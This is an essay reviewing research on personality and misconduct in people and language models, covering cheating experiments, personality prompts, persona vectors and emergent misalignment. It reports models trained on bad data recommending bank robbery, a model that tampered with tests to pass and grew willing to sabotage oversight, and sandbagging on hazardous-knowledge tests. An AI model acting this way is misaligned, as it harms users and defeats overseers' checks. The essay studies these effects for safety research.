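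Even when behavior is consistent, a trait predicts one act poorly. Any single act depends partly on luck, mood and circumstances. These influences tend to cancel out over many acts, while the stable tendency doesn't. If a trait correlates at r₁ with one act, and any two acts by the same person correlate at c, then its correlation with the average of k acts is:

rₖ = r₁ × √{k / [1 + (k − 1) × c]}

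The results of Heck and colleagues imply that, when the chance of winning is one in four, a single yes-or-no report of a win correlates with Honesty-Humility at only about −0.17. If any two reports from the same person correlate at 0.25, the trait would correlate at −0.30 with a person's average over ten rounds and at −0.34 over a hundred. More rounds would add almost nothing, because luck would have averaged out by then and the remaining unexplained variation would come from the part of people's stable tendency to cheat that Honesty-Humility doesn't capture.

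Researchers can also average repeated measurements of the predictor. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* reports an experiment in which 65 people decided 30 times whether to follow an arbitrary rule that cost them money. The number of times they followed it, a steadier measure than any single decision, correlated at −0.29 with the die rolls they reported about a week later. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.50 to −0.05.

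The same arithmetic applies to AI models. The rate at which a model responds harmfully across a million requests is an average, which a trait score has some chance of predicting. It is harder to predict whether one particular response should be blocked or whether a model will commit a single disastrous act.

### Incentives, detection and sanctions

The size of the reward affects cheating less than most people would guess. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments covering 44,050 choices. In 33 studies where researchers randomly assigned people to a higher or lower reward, higher rewards produced more lying in games where one player misleads another, but not in coin tosses, die rolls or puzzles that participants scored themselves.

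But an average of zero can hide real effects. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017), in *Does everyone have a price?*, studied individuals by having people roll dice repeatedly for stakes that exceeded €100. Some people cheated more as the stakes rose, and others cheated less. A third group lied for practically any sum, and a fourth never lied. The first two groups partly cancel out in an average, so the typical experiment, with one roll per person for a few euros, would miss both.

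The chance of getting caught seems to matter more. In *The role of perceived risk on dishonest decision making during a pandemic*, 270 people imagined that they owned a struggling business and filled in a form for government support. When nobody would check the forms in the scenario, 40.0% gave at least one false answer. The figure fell to 29.2% when one form in a hundred would be checked, and to 18.7% when one in ten would be.

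That drop, from 40% to 19%, is nearly as large as the gap between people one standard deviation below and one above average on Honesty-Humility. In odds, it is equivalent to a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations in the trait. But the participants had nothing real to gain or lose. The scenarios with checks also threatened prosecution, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the chance of detection from that of the penalty.

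Experiments with real payments also find that detection affects cheating, though only under some conditions. In *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, among people whose pay depended on the results they reported, removing any chance of detection raised the share who cheated by about 20 percent and more than doubled the average amount of cheating. It made no significant difference among those whose pay didn't. Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2017) found that severe sanctions substantially reduced deception when imposing them cost the punisher nothing, but they note that punishment had not always worked in earlier studies.

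Words alone can change behavior too, though less reliably. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty*, Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 21,506 people played a tax game for money, most of them after taking one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect.

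An oath read just before a task is probably the closest human equivalent of a prompt that tells a model to be honest, and here whether it worked depended on its exact wording. Zickfeld and colleagues also describe a retest of a famous finding that people cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments. In the original experiment, people who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than a comparison group. When 25 laboratories repeated the experiment, the main analysis found that those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more, a difference that chance could easily explain.

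That failure is a reason to be cautious about the whole literature. Gerlach and colleagues found substantial signs of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty, and journals have retracted several papers in the field after allegations of data fraud. The estimates for Honesty-Humility are probably more reliable than most, because Heck and colleagues included unpublished studies and worked from raw data.

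How much a trait affects cheating also depends on the situation. In the experiment reported in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, the temptation was strong enough that 75% of participants cheated, and they didn't differ significantly in Honesty-Humility from those who didn't cheat. When nearly everyone cheats, there is little variation for a trait to explain. Ordinary changes in incentives don't seem to have this effect. *Engel und Dämonen auf dem Boden der Tatsachen*, a project summary published by the German Research Foundation (DFG), reports that sanctions and incentives affected cheating, but that people high in Honesty-Humility lied less in every study except where the lie benefited someone in need.

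Honesty-Humility combines honesty with fairness and a lack of greed, and these can conflict. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* found that people high in the trait sometimes misreported an outcome to make the payoffs more equal, though the pattern wasn't fully consistent across three studies. Someone whose Honesty-Humility increased might therefore tell fewer selfish lies but more generous ones.

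### Changing a person's traits

All the trait results so far compare different people. The closest human counterpart to steering is a program that deliberately changes someone's personality, and there is very little evidence on whether such programs reduce misconduct.

Southern Methodist University's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* describes a study by Nathan Hudson, a psychologist there. More than 460 students said which of their traits they wanted to change and received tasks to match. Tasks meant to increase agreeableness included donating money they would normally spend on themselves and asking a stranger about their life. The students answered personality questions every week for four months. Those who did the agreeableness tasks ended with lower scores on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, even if they had said at the start they wanted more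 of these traits. Tasks aimed at the other Big Five traits didn't lower all three.

This is encouraging evidence that a change in one trait can spread to others. But the outcome was a questionnaire score, and SMU reports no measure of cheating, aggression or other misconduct. Students who have spent months doing kind things on instruction will probably describe themselves as kinder, whether or not they would still lie for €5. They also chose which traits to work on, so those who did the agreeableness tasks may already have differed from the rest.

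UBC Magazine's *When charm turns toxic* reports that prisoners with clinical psychopathy who go through treatment are less likely to commit new crimes after release. It does not report that the treatment made anyone less psychopathic. Treatment may have taught them to avoid trouble, or the prisoners who agreed to it may have already wanted to stop committing crimes.

*Beyond attention* (2026) reports an experiment that intervened on people and then measured paid cheating, although it changed brain chemistry, not a trait. Healthy adults privately rolled a die 25 times, each time with an even chance of winning a prize worth £1. They cheated less on methylphenidate, the drug sold as Ritalin for attention disorders. People often take it to improve their self-control, yet Hilbig and colleagues found no link between self-control and cheating. The drug may reduce cheating in some other way, but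 if it works through self-control, then changing a trait can reduce cheating even when that trait doesn't predict who cheats.

To test the human counterpart of steering properly, researchers would randomly assign people to a program that raises Honesty-Humility or to a control program, and later give everyone a paid cheating task. If the program raised the trait by one standard deviation and the whole correlation were causal, cheating would fall from about 25% to 15%. With a single report per person and a one-in-four chance of winning, they would need around 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If the trait rose by only half a standard deviation, they would need about 2,300 per group. Having each person roll repeatedly, as in the methylphenidate experiment, would reduce those numbers.

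## Personality questionnaires and personality prompts given to language models

Researchers have rarely changed people's personalities and then measured how often they cheat, but they can attempt this with a language model by adding a few lines to the prompt. Two studies did so and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to adopt a personality changed how it described itself but barely changed its behavior. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that similar prompts could lower scores on tests of truthfulness and ethics by 20 to 40 percentage points.

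### Questionnaire scores as predictors

Han and colleagues began with models that had no assigned personality. They gave 12 chat models, from a small version of Qwen2.5 up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a standard Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology, which produced five scores:

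- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them.
- **Stereotyping:** the model matches good and bad attributes to names from different social groups.
- **Calibration:** the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
- **Self-consistency:** the model reviews its answers and states its confidence again.
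- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion and may switch sides.

Han and colleagues treat calibration and self-consistency as two forms of honesty, although neither would detect a lie.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone should make only about 5% significant, so the questionnaire scores seem to have some relation to behavior. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, and chance would give 50%, so human research doesn't help to predict what that relation is. Qwen3-235B was the only model that did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

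This test is weak because scores that hardly vary can't predict much. For each model, Han and colleagues compared runs that differed only in temperature, the wording of the standing instructions and chance, and chat training had already made models' Big Five scores 40% less variable.

Kocielnik and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, repeated the comparison with 11 models and twice as many conditions per model. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a behavior, three were significant, and only one of those had the expected sign. If every true correlation had been 0.2, which is typical for people, about 27 should have been significant. So too little data doesn't fully explain why so few correlations were significant.

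Questions about a specific behavior predicted it better. Before the card game, for example, the researchers asked the model whether it intended to turn cards carefully. Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the answers' correlation with behavior averaged 0.40 when the task followed in the same conversation. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the one for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. When the sycophancy questions and task shared a conversation, the model's earlier answers had apparently acted as a prompt that its later behavior followed.

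Both of these studies look for patterns within a single model, whereas *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared different models. The models answered a questionnaire about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The same human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of AI judges, so noisy ratings don't explain the low correlation.

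The scale in that questionnaire most closely related to safety is guardedness, the tendency to refuse ambiguous requests. Models' self-reported guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings, so self-reports are evidently a poor way to identify cautious models.

### Telling a model to be agreeable

Han and colleagues then told the 12 models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy, and separately told them to be self-regulated and measured risk-taking. They chose these pairs because agreeable people tend to go along with others and self-controlled people tend to take fewer risks.

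Their analysis runs in an unusual direction. It asks how well a score reveals whether the model had received the personality prompt. With one way of writing the prompt, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received it by about 52. Each additional standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied those odds by 1.03, which is practically nothing. Risk-taking revealed nothing reliable about the self-regulation prompt either. (Experiments that edit activations to change Dark Triad traits have found a similar split between self-report and behavior.)

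With another of the three ways of writing the prompt, however, the multiplier for sycophancy was about 1.4 and statistically clear. That corresponds roughly to a d of 0.3, a modest effect for a prompt that greatly changed the model's questionnaire answers. Han and colleagues tested personality prompts only on sycophancy and risk-taking, so their experiment doesn't show how such prompts affect refusals, lies or manipulation.

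### Strings of adjectives

Fitz and colleagues prompted five models to respond in a way that matched a description made up of about ten Big Five adjectives, each preceded by "extremely". For low conscientiousness, the adjectives were unsure, messy, irresponsible, lazy, undisciplined, impractical, extravagant, disorganized, negligent and careless. This prompt lowered GPT-4.1's conscientiousness score on a questionnaire from 4.05 to 1.10 on a five-point scale, as intended.

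The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice tests. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. ETHICS has five parts, including commonsense morality, in which the model judges whether everyday actions are wrong. MMLU covers general knowledge. For sycophancy, the researchers told the model that its answer to a factual question was wrong and counted how often it changed the answer. The table shows each score in percent, first without a personality prompt and then with the low-conscientiousness prompt.

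| Model | TruthfulQA | ETHICS (commonsense) | MMLU | Changed answer when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 → 44.4 | 71.4 → 38.7 | 84.6 → 67.8 | 9.5 → 98.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.5 → 43.3 | 67.0 → 45.2 | 77.8 → 69.8 | 79.2 → 87.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6 → 50.6 | 63.0 → 51.3 | 63.5 → 58.9 | 91.7 → 83.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 77.2 → 65.0 | 64.9 → 60.1 | 89.0 → 86.3 | 62.5 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 → 72.9 | 71.5 → 67.0 | 89.4 → 88.3 | 40.5 → 80.7 |

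Fitz and colleagues call the effect of low conscientiousness "catastrophic". The word fits the results for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B but not the other three models, and Llama-3-8B gained a point on TruthfulQA. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt's wording. When the researchers varied the tone and word order of the prompts, the average gap between the high- and low-conscientiousness versions was 13.5 points on TruthfulQA and 14.3 on commonsense morality.

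### Disposition or carelessness

These drops could mean that the prompt gave the model worse values, or that the model was acting careless and answering badly. GPT-4.1 lost 17 points on MMLU, which has little to do with values, so carelessness must explain part of the result.

Random guessing can't explain all of the drop in GPT-4.1's scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing on about 28% of them would account for its loss there. Guessing equally often on commonsense morality, where the answer is either "wrong" or "not wrong", would have lowered its score from 71 to about 65. Its actual score was 39, below the roughly 50 expected from guessing on every question. GPT-4.1 was either picking answers it could have recognized as mistaken or often failing to give a usable answer, which automatic scoring tends to count as an error.

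If the TruthfulQA drop reflected a willingness to deceive, a model told to be extremely dishonest should do at least as badly as one told to be extremely careless. But GPT-4.1 still scored 80.5 under the low-agreeableness prompt, whose adjectives include "dishonest" and "immoral", and four of the five models lost about three points or less. The wrong options on TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions that a lazy person would repeat, so GPT-4.1's score most likely dropped because it was playing a careless character.

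The wording of the low-conscientiousness prompt can also explain the jump in sycophancy from 9.5% to 98.8%. Its first adjective is "unsure", and a model told to be extremely unsure is close to following instructions when it backs down after being told its answer is wrong.

Fitz and colleagues found that two prompts gave GPT-4.1 nearly the same conscientiousness score but very different benchmark scores. Its conscientiousness score was 1.10 under a prompt for low conscientiousness alone and 1.17 under one that added low agreeableness and high extraversion. With the combined prompt, it scored 83.7 on MMLU instead of 67.8, and 74.2 on TruthfulQA instead of 44.4. The drop in performance seems to depend on the whole description, which the conscientiousness score doesn't capture.

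Prompting for low agreeableness alone gives better evidence of a change in disposition. It lowered the commonsense morality score by at least 20 points in all five models. Three of them lost less than two points on MMLU, so they clearly hadn't become careless. But the prompt had told them to be immoral, so their approval of immoral acts is hardly surprising. GPT-4.1's scores on three of the other four parts of ETHICS moved by less than two points, so it still mostly understood morality.

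Judging an action on a multiple-choice test is also different from doing harm. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) measures unsafe responses directly and reports that a low-conscientiousness prompt made Llama-3.1-8B dangerous across most categories of harm.

Steering can reduce a model's competence even when no prompt asks for carelessness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, changed traits by turning individual neurons up or down instead of prompting. They steered four models towards the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. All ten settings, including high conscientiousness, lowered every model's score on a test of multi-step reasoning. Any study that reports lower ethics or truthfulness scores after steering therefore also needs to check competence.

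### Hazardous knowledge

Fitz and colleagues also count lower WMDP scores among the drops in safety-relevant measures. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Under low conscientiousness, GPT-4.1's score on the biology questions fell from 86.0 to 70.4.

This isn't clearly a loss of safety, because a model that gets such questions wrong is less useful to an attacker. WMDP was designed partly to measure whether removing dangerous knowledge from a model had worked, and for that purpose a lower score is better.

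The drop isn't much of a gain either, because the knowledge is still in the model's weights and returns when the developer removes the prompt, and an attacker who controls the prompt wouldn't ask for a careless assistant. It matters more to evaluators. If a few adjectives can lower a model's score on hazardous knowledge by 16 points, testing the model in the wrong persona could make it look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Fitz and colleagues raise a similar concern under the name "sandbagging", or performing below one's real ability.

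### Raising a trait and lowering it

The two studies disagree much less once we separate raising a trait from lowering it. Han and colleagues only tried to raise agreeableness and self-regulation, while the dramatic results of Fitz and colleagues come from lowering traits. Both studies measured sycophancy while changing agreeableness, so we can compare those results directly. The next table shows how often, in percent, the models tested by Fitz and colleagues changed their answers when challenged.

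| Model | Low agreeableness | No personality prompt | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.4 | 79.2 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 23.9 | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.2 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

Lowering agreeableness reduced the rate by 36 points on average. Raising it increased the rate by less than 2 points on average, but the rate rose in some models and fell in others. These results are close to what Han and colleagues found, even though they used moral dilemmas and different models.

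Conscientiousness shows the same asymmetry. The high-conscientiousness prompt raised GPT-4.1's questionnaire score to the maximum of 5.00 but left its TruthfulQA score unchanged at 83.2. Across the five models, the average change on TruthfulQA was about zero. Raising conscientiousness is the direction that matters for safety, because developers want to make models more conscientious.

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found a similar pattern in groups of cooperating models, where prompts for low agreeableness had large effects and prompts for high agreeableness added little. It suggests that training has made models so cooperative that there is little room for more. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 gave in to 40.5% of challenges without a personality prompt, and making it more agreeable didn't raise that rate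 even though there was plenty of room for an increase.

The table also shows that low agreeableness worsened moral judgments but made every model less sycophantic. A developer who lowered agreeableness to stop a model from flattering users could therefore worsen its moral judgments.

### A joyful model

Pleasant traits and moods can have drawbacks too. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards emotions and Big Five traits, then tested its safety, truthfulness and fairness.

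The model refused less often and was more easily tricked into unsafe answers when it was made joyful, whether by activation steering or by a prompt. In one example, a user asked where to find protected species in order to poach them. The unsteered model and an angry version both refused. The joyful version listed gorillas, whales, sea turtles and manatees with their locations in a cheerful tone, though the list was too general to help a poacher much.

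Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the joyful model as less toxic, apparently meaning less toxic than the angry one. In the one example for which they give scores, the joyful model's toxicity was 0.39, compared with 0.41 for the unsteered model and 0.91 for the angry one. But the angry model was somewhat better at protecting private information. An evaluator who checked only for offensive language would have wrongly identified the angry model as the safety problem.

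Joy is a mood, not a trait, but steering towards traits also had mixed effects. Activation steering towards conscientiousness reduced toxicity, while steering towards agreeableness made the model agree with more stereotypes. Some of the measured side effects may be grading errors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that automated judges have difficulty grading emotional text and sometimes mark a correct answer as a failure because enthusiastic language obscures it.

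### A strong lever or detached self-description

Fitz and colleagues call personality a "first-order determinant" of model safety. Han and colleagues think current training shapes what models say more than it shapes their dispositions. Both have good evidence, partly because they studied different questions. Much of Han and colleagues' evidence concerns prediction, while Fitz and colleagues tested only interventions.

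Self-reports can also miss a change that is obvious in a model's writing. In one of Banayeeanzade and colleagues' setups, activation steering made 73% of a model's free-form responses express the intended emotion, but the model picked that emotion on a multiple-choice questionnaire less than 2% of the time. An unchanged questionnaire score therefore doesn't prove that steering failed.

The strongest case for using personality to change a model's behavior comes from training. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 short statements such as "I insult people". During training, an algorithm altered the model's activations to push it towards agreeing, and the model had to learn to disagree anyway. None of the statements mentioned weapons, crime or refusing requests.

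The unsafe-response rate nonetheless fell to nearly zero for direct harmful requests and for most of five methods of getting around a model's safeguards. This is a much larger improvement than any personality prompt from Han and colleagues or Fitz and colleagues produced. The model's general abilities were mostly unaffected, but its refusal rate for harmless requests that looked harmful rose from 53% to 66%.

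It is less clear whether the improvement came from a better personality. Merzouk and colleagues also trained versions with the answers reversed, so that the model learned to agree that it insults people, and versions with statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. These versions could also reach an unsafe-response rate of 5% or less, but with a severe loss of general ability. A badly damaged model may be safe only because it can no longer give a useful answer to any request, harmful or not. Training on the right traits seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model competent while it learned to refuse.

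Developers also can't rely on human psychology to choose which trait to steer. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on text showing the high or low end of each Big Five trait, then tried to trick each version into unsafe answers. The version trained on low agreeableness was the hardest to trick, even though low agreeableness is among the better predictors of misconduct in people.

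## Persona vectors for malice, sycophancy and hallucination

Models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behavior poorly, so some researchers look for traits in a model's activations instead. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed the best-known method in a fellowship program at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes their experiments on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make up facts).

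### From a description to a vector

The method starts from the name of a trait and a short written description of it. An AI model turns the description into opposing instructions, some encouraging the trait and others discouraging it. Two later papers that reuse the method, by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe the remaining steps:

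1. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction.
2. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Angell and colleagues keep a response to an encouraging instruction only if its trait score is at least 50, and a response to the opposite instruction only if its score is below 50. All responses need a coherence score of at least 50.
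3. For each response they keep, the researchers average the model's activations at a given layer over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response.
4. They average the results within each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

If the evil responses averaged (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both groups. Any other consistent difference between the groups stays in v, so if the evil responses also tend to be ruder or more theatrical, v will partly represent rudeness or theatricality.

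The procedure is automatic, so researchers can repeat it for almost any trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 traits, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds that the standard procedure fails for some traits.

The directions form long before a model becomes an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from copies of OLMo-3 7B saved during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early copies could still steer the finished chat model. Later training made the model express evil and sycophancy less, but evidently didn't remove the directions.

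### Forecasting a response before it is written

To measure how strongly a trait is present, researchers project the activations h onto the vector:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |v| is the length of v. If h were (4, 5) and v were (2, 0), the projection would be 8/2, or 4. A higher number means the activations lie further in the direction of the trait. Researchers can compute the projection before the model starts its response, because processing the prompt already produces activations.

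In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers gave models various questions along with system prompts (standing instructions) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection onto the trait's persona vector tended to be high when the model was about to show the trait in its response.

A system prompt that asks for evil raises both the projection onto the persona vector and the evilness of the response. When prompts vary, the projection could therefore predict evil responses well just by reflecting which prompt the model received, and a developer could make the same prediction by reading the prompt. A useful monitor has to predict which responses will go wrong when the instructions stay the same.

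A made-up case shows how different the two results can be. Suppose half of the system prompts encourage a trait and half discourage it. The two groups' average projections are four standard deviations apart, and so are their average trait scores, using the standard deviation within a group. Suppose also that the projection contains no information about the score within either group. For two equal groups whose averages are g standard deviations apart on both measures, the correlation across all responses is:

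r = (g/2)² / [1 + (g/2)²]

With g = 4, the pooled correlation r is 0.80, even though the correlation within each type of prompt is zero. A pooled correlation therefore can't show how well a vector would work as a monitor. Anthropic describes only the pooled pattern, which shows that the vector distinguishes very different prompts.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) has a similar limitation. It reports that projections rose with the amount of a trait written into the system prompt, across five levels with five prompts each. The variation again came from the prompts, and this analysis didn't involve the model's responses.

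The human correlations of about 0.15 to 0.40 between personality and workplace misconduct compare different people, and the outcome, such as theft, is separate from the trait. The persona vector correlations compare responses to different prompts, and the outcome is the trait itself, as scored by a judge model. The researchers also use the same kind of scoring to select the responses from which they compute the vector. A high correlation therefore shows that the vector tracks the judge's scores for evil, but not that it predicts a separate harm.

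A closer human comparison would be the correlation between people's scores on a conscientiousness questionnaire and their colleagues' ratings of their conscientiousness. We expect this correlation to be higher than the one between conscientiousness and theft.

### Steering during generation

Adding a persona vector while the model writes tests whether the vector affects behavior. When the researchers added the evil vector, the models began to describe unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. This supports the claim that adding a persona vector changes the trait it represents.

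Subtracting a vector reduces the trait, but it can also damage the model. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, measured this damage in Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model more likely to make false statements.

The researchers then subtracted the hallucination vector during generation until the hallucination score returned to its original level, about 20 out of 100. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, and the model also did much worse on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Steering had suppressed true statements along with false ones. This may be because the model represents newly learned facts and fabrications similarly, since its original training gave little support for either.

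### Forecasting and preventing changes from fine-tuning

Persona vectors can also help predict how fine-tuning will change a model's traits. Before training, researchers compare the responses in a training set with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training responses lie further along the evil direction, training on them should make the model more evil. Anthropic reports that this comparison predicted well which training sets would induce which traits.

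*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern when it measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model along the evil vector. Training on responses written in the voice of an evil character moved models further than training on incorrect advice did, and the resulting models expressed more evil. In both cases, the models differed in their training sets, some of which the researchers had built to induce bad traits. Such contrasts make forecasting easier than the subtler differences between ordinary training sets would.

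The same measurement can screen individual training examples. The researchers trained models on real conversations from a public collection, selecting those with the highest projections, those with the lowest, or a random set. The examples that scored highest for sycophancy induced the most sycophancy. The pattern held even after an AI judge removed examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the flagged examples looked innocent, such as romantic roleplay for sycophancy and confident answers to vague questions for hallucination.

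Simpler screening may catch much of the overtly bad data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each harmful training example contributed to a model's later misbehavior, then filtered the data and retrained. Their estimates identified consequential examples, but so did a simple harmfulness score that didn't use the model's internals. Persona vectors probably have the largest advantage over simpler screening on data that doesn't look harmful.

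If a developer has to use the problematic data, the researchers suggest "preventative steering", which means adding the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training responses more likely. If the added vector already pushes the model towards hallucination, for example, the weights don't have to change as much in that direction. The developer removes the vector after fine-tuning, which also removes its push towards the trait.

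In the experiment with new facts, this worked much better than steering during generation. Chen and Arditi again brought the hallucination score back to about 20, but this time the model kept 79% accuracy on the new facts and its MMLU score did not drop.

### Preventing a trait and preventing harm

While those experiments checked whether the model remained capable, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it still refused harmful requests. This is a rare test of a persona vector against a separate harm. They fine-tuned three models on data that induces sycophancy or hallucination, with and without preventative steering, and measured how often the models gave unsafe responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

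The table shows the results at the greatest steering strength. Without steering, all the trait scores were between 89 and 100 after fine-tuning.

| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Unsafe responses, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2% → 6.3% |
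| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48% → 48% |

The change in the trait predicted the change in harm very poorly. In Llama, unsafe responses rose slightly when steering lowered sycophancy by at least 61 points, but fell by 39 points when steering lowered hallucination by less than 6 points.

A likely explanation is that training on the hallucination data had itself damaged the models' refusals. Without steering, Llama gave unsafe responses to 61% of requests after training on hallucination data but to only 8% after training on sycophancy data. Preventative steering may therefore have limited that damage without making the models safer than they were originally. Hallucination and compliance with unsafe requests could plausibly share a direction, because a model trained to make up answers is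 also learning not to decline.

The results also depend on the test. For Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy steering left the HarmBench rate unchanged, but compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, and the harm score on StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise. The large reductions under hallucination steering are less likely to be noise, because they appeared in all three models.

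### The toxic persona

Research on emergent misalignment provides the strongest evidence that something like a trait can control a wide range of harmful behavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

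Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the original model with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

One feature stood out, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it was strongly active on prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model talk like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

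The feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they increased in misaligned models. The models had also been trained on either good or bad data, so the two groups were already far apart.

In an experiment that mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active before misaligned behavior appeared. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

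A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. Other evaluations showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety oversight.

Even so, the feature doesn't control every kind of bad behavior. Steering towards it increased illegal recommendations and sabotage of oversight, but not factual errors or "tool deception", in which a model confidently answers a question that requires a tool it doesn't have. A separate feature, active in text about characters lying to each other, did increase tool deception. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona could therefore miss some forms of dishonesty.

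The misalignment score also partly measures the persona, because the grader counts fantasies about enslaving people as misaligned, as well as recommendations of crimes. A villainous persona can be expected to produce such fantasies. The recommendations to commit crimes and the sabotage are better evidence of harmful behavior, because they involve advice or choices that could do harm.

Wang and colleagues started with a harmful behavior, searched a huge number of features for one that controlled it, and then gave that feature a trait-like name. In ordinary trait-level steering, a developer starts with a trait such as agreeableness and has no guarantee that it controls the behavior of interest.

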